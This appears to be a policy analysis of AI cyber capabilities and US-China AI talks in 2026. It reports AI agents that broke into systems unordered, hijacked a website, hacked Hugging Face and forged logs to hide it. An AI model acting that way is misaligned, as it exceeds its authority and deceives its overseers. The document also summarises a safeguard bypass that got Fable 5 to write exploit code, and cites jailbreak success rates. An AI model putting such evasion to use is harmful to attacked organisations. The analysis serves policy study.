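Every model at the frontier of general ability since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Comparisons of hacking ability are usually between American closed models, which people can use only through the developer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The leading open-weight models are now Chinese. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared closed models with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later estimate by Barry, covers Zhipu's next model.

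| What the estimate covers | Lag behind the American frontier |
|---|---|
| Chinese models' general ability since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Cyber ability of leading open-weight models released January to September 2025 (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

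If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the leading model can handle tasks about a half to a third as long.

The gap looks wider on the hardest work. In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to build working attacks. It scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the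 most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 did not verifiably solve any of the real-product challenges either, but it was much more reliable over a long attack than earlier open-weight models. It finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, so a model that anyone can download can sometimes break through a small, badly defended company network unaided.

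Some evidence from the autumn suggests a narrower gap. In October DeepSeek came second overall in a cyber ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the South Korean trade press report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026). Outside testers usually get the public versions of American models, which refuse many hacking requests, so such a ranking may overstate DeepSeek's relative ability. AISI and CAISI avoid this problem by testing American models with safeguards off.

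In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote in a joint report that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Their main example is a Zhipu model that an American developer judged comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. By the committees' own account, Mythos Preview was five months older, so the example shows a lead only about a month shorter than the one assumed, and the chairmen were arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. Their claim that such a lead isn't safe is stronger, because five months protects only those who use the time to prepare.

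### Russia, the United Kingdom and Israel

None of the other three states has a company at the frontier. Russia's main developers, Sber and Yandex, make capable Russian-language models, but American export controls limit the chips they can buy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in Russia, and some Russian firms build on Chinese models instead. T-Bank based its T-Pro models on Qwen, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Russian hackers can download the same Chinese models, so Russia's access to AI for cyber operations depends partly on Chinese companies continuing to publish them.

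A large part of Google DeepMind, a frontier laboratory, is in Britain. Its headquarters are in London, but it belongs to an American company. Britain's other advantage is its AI Security Institute (AISI). American developers let the institute test their models, often before release and with the safeguards off, so British officials know more about frontier AI than officials of almost any other government outside the United States. But that access depends on the companies' consent and on American law.

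Israel's model developers are small by comparison, and its armed forces have relied on American cloud companies. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200 was using the company's servers to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. The *Guardian* had also reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Arabic conversations, which would make it less dependent, for some tasks, on American companies that can withdraw their services.

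A ban on training models above an agreed size would therefore do much less direct harm to these three states than to the United States or China. They would lose more from a rule that restricted access to models, and Russia would lose most from one that stopped companies from publishing weights. But a limit on disruptive operations would harm Russia considerably, whoever makes the best model.

### What the scores leave out about state arsenals

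A model is only one part of an offensive cyber programme. The tests don't measure the access an agency has already gained, the zero-days it holds or the people it can send into a building. Israel would score nothing for a national frontier model, yet it probably helped build Stuxnet before such models existed. An agency's expert operators could also correct the mistakes of a mediocre model.

AISI's estimate of the Chinese lag covers only models that companies have released. A Chinese laboratory may have a better unreleased model, or an intelligence service may have trained a released model further on its own records of successful break-ins. American laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. The true gap could therefore be larger or smaller than AISI's estimate, and a negotiator in Beijing or Washington would need to know which.

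The tests also provide little evidence of how well an attack would work against defenders who fight back. Zero Energy is harder than earlier ranges, but testers still decide how many attempts the model gets. A military commander may get only one, at a set time, against a system that was updated the same day. High scores show that a state could automate a good deal of hacking work, but not that it has done so or that its commanders trust the result.

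### Why a leader would refuse

A state that leads in AI can be in the same position as the leader in the worked bargaining example, which did better without a ban. Models help at almost every stage of an intrusion, so the side with better models can attack more targets with the same number of people. The Pentagon's warning about "fast followers" suggests that American officials expect the advantage to go to whoever adopts AI first.

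The second reason for refusing limits is technical. General models, like hacking tools, serve both attackers and defenders, and developers have struggled to separate the two uses. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because attackers can disguise one task as another. When it strengthened the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, they also blocked more ordinary programming work, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Even strong safeguards miss some harmful requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one in twelve still succeeds.

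Companies partly separate defensive from offensive use by choosing which customers get which model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations that defend networks. A treaty can't sort states this way, because each of the five is both a defender and an attacker. An agreement to make models worse at hacking would also make all five worse at finding flaws in their own software, and it would not bind criminals. But a promise not to use a model against hospitals would not weaken the five powers' defences.

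American officials also describe the lead as protection. On 20 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on television that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Earlier that week the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in data centres abroad.

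Bessent has a point. AISI also describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. An administration could sincerely believe this and have no plans to attack anyone. But a lead protects only those who use it, and a water company that has not installed last year's fixes is no safer because a company in California has a better model.

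If a lead is a defence, any Chinese progress is a reason for the United States to go faster, however large its lead already is, and any limit on the leader looks like disarmament. Officials in Beijing can use the same reasoning to conclude that being behind leaves China undefended. Neither government would then accept a freeze at current levels, because China would be behind permanently if both sides complied and the United States would lose its lead if China cheated.

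### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 Washington showed how it might unilaterally restrict a powerful model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the order.

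The order covered only foreigners, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off access to the models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order denied Chinese hackers little that they could not already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic was defending its own product, however, and its account of the government's reasons is partly inference. The Washington Examiner's *US and China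 reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) attributed the order to a hacking incident linked to China, but neither of Anthropic's statements mentions one.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5, including for its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for government testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a fragile truce.

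The episode fits the idea that Washington wants to restrict others' access to powerful AI while keeping its own. The order excluded British and Israeli citizens along with Chinese ones, even though AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. American organisations got the stronger model back first. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the order limited what American agencies could do with either model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, so the government's concern extended beyond Anthropic.

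But the distinction between Americans and foreigners may have come more from the law than from strategy. Export controls restrict transfers to foreigners, and officials who wanted to act within hours would naturally use a power they already had. They also dropped the restriction after 18 days, which a government would not do if its main aim were to keep foreigners away from the technology.

Anthropic complied the same day. A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so a government can stop people from using it almost at once. No government has that power over attack code, or over a model whose weights are already public. An agreement to limit closed frontier models would therefore be unusually easy for Washington to enforce at home, but China could verify very little of U.S. compliance.

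### A lead that keeps expiring

A country that leads in AI by only months might do better to accept a limit while it still has a lead to trade. Arms treaties commonly take years to negotiate, and a free Chinese model would probably match the best American model from the start of talks before the talks ended.

That reasoning is weaker than it looks. Chinese models have caught up with each American model within about a year, but since 2023 they have never caught up with the newest one. An American official can therefore reasonably expect the United States to be ahead next year too. The short lag is a reason to worry that any particular capability will spread, but much less of a reason to think the United States is about to lose its lead.

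The argument about the spread to criminals is more persuasive. AISI calculated that one full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with the American model Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also describe an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks and other financial firms within days in late September and early October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Once a company has published a model's weights, neither the company nor its government can recall them.

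This kind of danger threatens all five states at once, and in the worked example a shared danger makes a deal easier to keep. But a treaty between states would not stop a gang that already has the model. Governments worried about this are more likely to want controls on who may publish or use powerful models. They may also want more offensive capability, since Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Force disrupt criminals by hacking them. Fear of criminals could therefore lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate on AI without making either more willing to restrain its own hackers.

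### Stored vulnerabilities that spoil

AI also threatens the stocks of zero-days that states would otherwise be reluctant to give up, because other people may use it to find and report the same flaws. A 2017 RAND study of privately held flaws estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of a stock each year.

If outsiders find a share *r* of the remaining flaws every year, the share that survives *t* years is (1 − *r*)^*t*. The table compares RAND's rate with two higher ones. Also in 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of browser and phone flaws to estimate that researchers independently rediscovered 15 to 20 per cent of them within a year. The 30 per cent rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured what widespread AI bug-finding might do.

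| Rediscovered each year | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 84% | 66% |
| 15% (low end of Herr and colleagues' estimate) | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| 30% (assumed, with AI) | 70% | 34% | 8% |

To keep 100 working flaws in stock, an agency would have to find about six replacements a year at RAND's rate and 30 at the assumed rate. These figures leave out flaws that stop working because the maker rewrites the program, so real stocks shrink faster than any row of the table shows.

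AI could plausibly raise the rate at which others find flaws that an agency is keeping secret. Thousands of companies can now run the same few models over the same widely used programs, and they will tend to find the same flaws, including some the agency knows about. AI could also lower the rate in places, because programmers use it to write large amounts of new code, which adds new flaws for everyone to look for.

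If stockpiled software flaws lose their value this quickly, a state gives up less by disclosing one to the software's maker, and officials who decide whether to keep a flaw secret should lean further towards disclosure. States would also give up less under a shared limit on stockpiling than they would have in 2017. This is the best argument that AI makes states more willing to accept restraint.

But the same models that make old flaws useless also find new ones. A state with the best model could replace the flaws it loses faster than its rivals could, which would make the model more valuable than the stockpile. It would then be more willing to limit its stockpile but more determined not to limit its models. It would also have a reason to use each flaw before someone fixes it, perhaps to plant hidden access that would survive the fix. AI might therefore make stockpiles smaller and pre-positioning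 more common.

States may not need as many zero-days. The Chrome test that AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 started from publicly known flaws, and the American models turned about half of them into complete attacks. An attacker who can build a working attack within hours of a fix appearing, before most owners have installed it, has a steady supply of vulnerable systems to target. A limit on secret flaws would not change that.

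### Spying to check an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Satellites could find the large data centres, but they could not show whether the chips inside were being used to train a banned model or to answer customers' questions. A government could also split the training among several sites or use better methods to get the same ability from less computing.

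*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) divides the possible checks into those that need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, those that need inspectors on site, and those that rely on special features in the chips. The last two need the rival's consent, and the chips also need engineering that both sides trust. Until those conditions are met, each government would have to depend heavily on its intelligence services, and the most direct evidence of what a laboratory is training is on the laboratory's own network.

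In their 1972 arms control agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to interfere with the satellites the other used to check compliance. A similar clause protecting hackers would be much harder to accept, because a spy who breaks into an AI laboratory to see how large its model is may be able to copy the model, whereas a satellite photographing a missile silo cannot take the missile. The laboratory would also face the familiar problem of telling whether an intruder had come to spy or to sabotage.

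An AI agreement could therefore increase demand for cyber espionage. A government that signed one would have a new and respectable reason to refuse any limit on entering foreign networks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists want to go further and use the threat of attack to restrain AI development. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI system strong enough to dominate it. The threatened state would spy on the project and then sabotage it, at first perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run, and as a last resort by bombing the data centre. If each side knows the other can do this, neither should risk trying to dominate the other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

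The comparison with nuclear weapons is strained because each side could see that the other had missiles and knew roughly what they would do, while a saboteur would have to know how close a secret project was to success. A laboratory that keeps copies of its model can also restart a ruined training run within days. The proposal comes from outsiders and is not any government's declared policy, but a state could want the option of sabotage without adopting the doctrine.

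Anyone who wanted to be able to sabotage an AI laboratory would need offensive cyber tools. Breaking into a well-guarded laboratory takes months, so the saboteur would have to gain access before a crisis, a practice called pre-positioning. A rule that put AI data centres off limits, as other proposals do for hospitals and power grids, would remove the threat of sabotage that is supposed to keep the peace.

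The option of sabotaging a rival's AI by hacking is worth most to whichever state is behind. The United States can hope to stay ahead by building better models. China trails by some months and cannot buy the best chips, so hacking may be one of the few ways short of war that it could slow an American project it feared. Russia has no frontier laboratory to protect, so it would have even less to lose if states sabotaged one another's AI.

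## What the US-China AI talks of 2026 agreed and avoided

In the worked bargaining example, a shared danger makes a limit easier to keep. The United States and China faced such a danger in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into computer systems without orders from any government. In response, the two governments agreed to discuss AI regularly and to warn each other of incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Neither government publicly accepted a limit on its own hackers or models.

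### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start new talks on AI safety, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The Biden administration had held one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

Two incidents then became public. In the spring, a swarm of agents built by OpenAI had hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, and forged logs to cover their tracks. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), a Reuters article, reports both incidents.

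The leaders agreed to talk in May, so the July breach can't be the reason, but it probably changed what the talks were about. By early September, curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was at the top of the American list, according to anonymous sources of the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* cited in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026).

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng held the first round in New York on 19–20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. By 26 September, both governments had announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for incidents.

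Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Bessent said on television the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. They plan to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What each side wanted

One of Chen's anonymous sources said that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring "AI-directed cyberattacks". That term could cover attacks by a runaway agent or by one that a criminal or an army controls. The source also said that Washington had raised the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information to help prevent such attacks.

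Self-policing would work unevenly because American laboratories can monitor how customers use their closed models, while the leading Chinese laboratories can't see what people do with downloaded copies of theirs.

Companies would also find it hard to police their own governments. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. An American company can publish such a finding without much trouble, but it is very unlikely to warn Beijing about a Cyber Command operation. A Chinese laboratory is even less likely to report on the Ministry of State Security. The proposal might have helped against criminals and accidents, and it would not have reduced either government's capabilities. Still, neither government mentioned it when announcing the dialogue.

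According to Chen, the Americans were also worried about a Chinese company building a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, and about distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. In June the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model.

About two weeks before the summit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). An official who thinks this would want to hear about Chinese accidents and might welcome limits on Chinese models, but would be very reluctant to accept limits on American ones.

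Chen's sources said Chinese officials repeatedly stressed the importance of the talks and saw them as a major result for the leaders' summit. China's internet regulator warned publicly of "extreme AI loss of control risks". Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters that the Chinese side was also concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That concern was reasonable because the agents in both incidents were American.

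A blog affiliated with Chinese state media argued that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models. But equal limits would affect the two countries differently. A ceiling set just above the best Chinese model would restrict only American companies, at least until Chinese companies caught up.

Beijing's most concrete wish was to reopen the export controls that keep it from buying the best chips, according to *Nikkei Asia*'s sources. The New York talks did not cover those controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry nevertheless described the talks as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations would be a natural place to raise chips later, but the ministry did not give this as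 its reason for the description.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its export controls instead. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

Access to chips was probably the most valuable thing Washington had to trade. It could, for example, have offered some in return for a Chinese promise to test models for hacking ability before publishing them. Despite the summer's alarm, the administration was unwilling to bargain with the American lead. It may have expected China to take the chips and break the promise, or thought the promise was not worth the resulting loss of that lead.

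### What the announcements cover

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of results from the September summit, puts AI seventh. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", hold the next exchange in November and establish a communication channel for AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, and the American wording is almost the same as the Chinese. The main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese list and Xinhua's account of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen said "AI".

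The table covers the three AI outcomes and a related promise between the two militaries.

| Outcome | Binding? | Covers state cyber operations or espionage? | How anyone would check | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | No | Not mentioned | Nothing to check except that meetings happen | Agenda beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel (September) | No | Not mentioned | No method announced; each side would decide what to report | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
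| Human involvement in military AI decisions (November) | No | Espionage no; disruptive operations only if they count as "major military actions" | No method announced | "Major" and "involved" |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication (promised in September) | Not yet concluded in September | Not mentioned | No method announced | Its contents |

None of these is a treaty. The September results appeared in two separate national statements, and the November result is known mainly from a television interview.

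The incident channel is the most practical of the four. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick warning could stop Beijing from treating the accident as an attack. But it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

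These gaps could let a government keep quiet about an embarrassing incident without clearly breaking its word. It could also blame a deliberate operation on a runaway agent, and the victim might be unable to disprove this.

Even a well-designed channel depends on both sides wanting to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The 2015 agreement on commercial theft also set up a hotline, but it did not prevent the later dispute over whether China had kept its promise.

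### The military understanding

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in two slightly different ways in the same interview. According to AsiaOne, he first said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first version would cover an enormous number of small decisions, such as which radar signal to look at next, while the second would cover very few decisions.

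The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reports that Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, so his statement in Shenzhen was not a new concession.

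Bessent did not necessarily invent the understanding. Chinese summaries of leaders' meetings often leave things out, and Xi had endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024 with Joe Biden, then the American president. But if China ever launched an automated operation, American officials would have no Chinese text to cite. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that as of late November neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

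The understanding could still, in principle, restrict cyber operations. If a cyberattack that blacks out a city counts as a major military action, a person would have to be involved. The understanding resembles a limit on use that bars AI agents from carrying out disruptive operations without a human commander's order.

But that person might do very little. A commander could approve a campaign on Monday and let AI agents choose the targets, find the flaws and deliver the payloads for the rest of the week. Outsiders could not tell from the damage whether anyone had approved each step. Espionage and most pre-positioning would continue, because neither is normally a "major" military action.

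Armies also have their own reasons to keep humans in charge, since generals do not want a program to start a war. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it exempted cyber capabilities. The United States could therefore accept the Shenzhen understanding without changing much, and without changing its hacking operations at all if it applied the same exemption.

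### How the two governments and outsiders read the results

Bessent presented the talks as risk management between competitors. In New York in September, he said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a republished Reuters report. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The dialogue does not commit either side to slowing AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes.

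An exchange of testing methods would be modest but useful. Any future limit on what models may do in cyberattacks would need an agreed way to measure what they can do, and the two countries could start developing one without agreeing to any limit. They would have to be careful, though, because a good test of hacking ability also shows a developer what to improve.

Some former American officials gave Chow a more self-interested reason for AI safety talks, saying the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn similar things about the United States. A government can therefore gain from the talks even if it never intends to accept a limit.

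Beijing's public account of the talks puts more weight on development. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). This emphasis fits Beijing's wish for better chips and its other AI diplomacy, which mostly promotes access to AI.

Outside analysts mostly thought the September results were small but worth having. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Hours later, the White House published its statement on the dialogue and the channel, which was not a formal agreement either. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs,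 but quoted Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank, who saw an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable.

Some analysts were more enthusiastic and thought that the AI channel would matter more in the long run than the extension of the tariff truce, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). They may be right, since the truce lasts only until 10 January 2027 and the two sides could go on using the channel for decades. But the channel could matter more than a short trade truce without leading to limits on either country's capability.

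### A first step, or an agreement that cost nothing

Supporters of the first-step explanation can cite the Cold War. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in June 1963, signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later, and agreed to limits on missiles in 1972. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Chen that results would probably be limited, but that a channel for sharing observations about incidents would be an important starting point.

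But the hotline probably did not cause the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. A later communication link has not led to any limit on cyber operations. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear risk reduction centres to warn each other about cyber incidents, and they set up a working group, which stopped meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States used the link in 2016 to complain about Russian interference in its election.

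The institutions created in 2026 are at least a start. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports Bessent as saying that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year. Regular contact makes it easier to add new subjects to the talks, and officials who have handled a few harmless alerts together might trust each other more in a serious case. The administration also accepted a channel with its main rival while rejecting global governance of AI, so its objection to international arrangements has exceptions.

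The other explanation is that both governments agreed to communicate because doing so doesn't require them to give up any capability. The rest of the agenda fits this explanation. Beijing wanted better access to chips and didn't get it. Washington's complaint about distillation and its proposal for self-policing laboratories do not appear in the published AI results. No report of the agenda suggests that either side offered to discuss its own hacking, although American officials believe Chinese hackers are inside the networks of American water and power companies.

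In early September, China had also signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed G20 document that discourages governments from making rules specifically for AI, Chen reported. A government that expected to negotiate limits on AI soon would have had a reason not to sign, though China may have signed mainly to please its host before the summit.

Communication has small drawbacks. A government that reports a runaway agent admits that one of its companies lost control, and it may reveal what the model can do and how the company guards it. If American officials began to report such incidents promptly and in detail, they would be giving up some secrecy for safety. That would be better evidence of a change than the channel's announcement.

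The alarm over these incidents probably had such a limited effect because both governments were frightened by AI that nobody had ordered to attack. A ban on state cyber operations would not have stopped the agents that hacked Hugging Face, because no state sent them. Better containment in the laboratories might have stopped them, and a warning channel helps when containment fails. So officials can take the danger seriously and still see no reason in it to restrain their own hackers.

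A working channel could weaken the case for a treaty, because unrestricted competition is less dangerous when the two governments can clear up accidents quickly. In the worked example, that makes refusing a limit more attractive. But investigators could also learn from experience with alerts how to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which would make a future limit easier to check.

On the evidence up to late November, the two sides more likely agreed to communicate because it required little of them than because they were moving towards limits. This explanation accounts for both what they announced and what they left out, while the view that the talks were a first step towards limits depends mostly on what might happen later. But the channel was only two months old, the talks were private, and hotlines and early exchanges tend to look much the same whether or not a treaty follows.

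Later meetings could show which of the two explanations is right. A definition of "incident" that included government-ordered operations would go beyond what either government has accepted so far, and so would a Chinese text that confirmed the military understanding and applied it to cyber operations. The September statements promised another exchange on AI by the end of November, but neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a separate session of the dialogue. Reuters expected tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to be the issues left for Miami.
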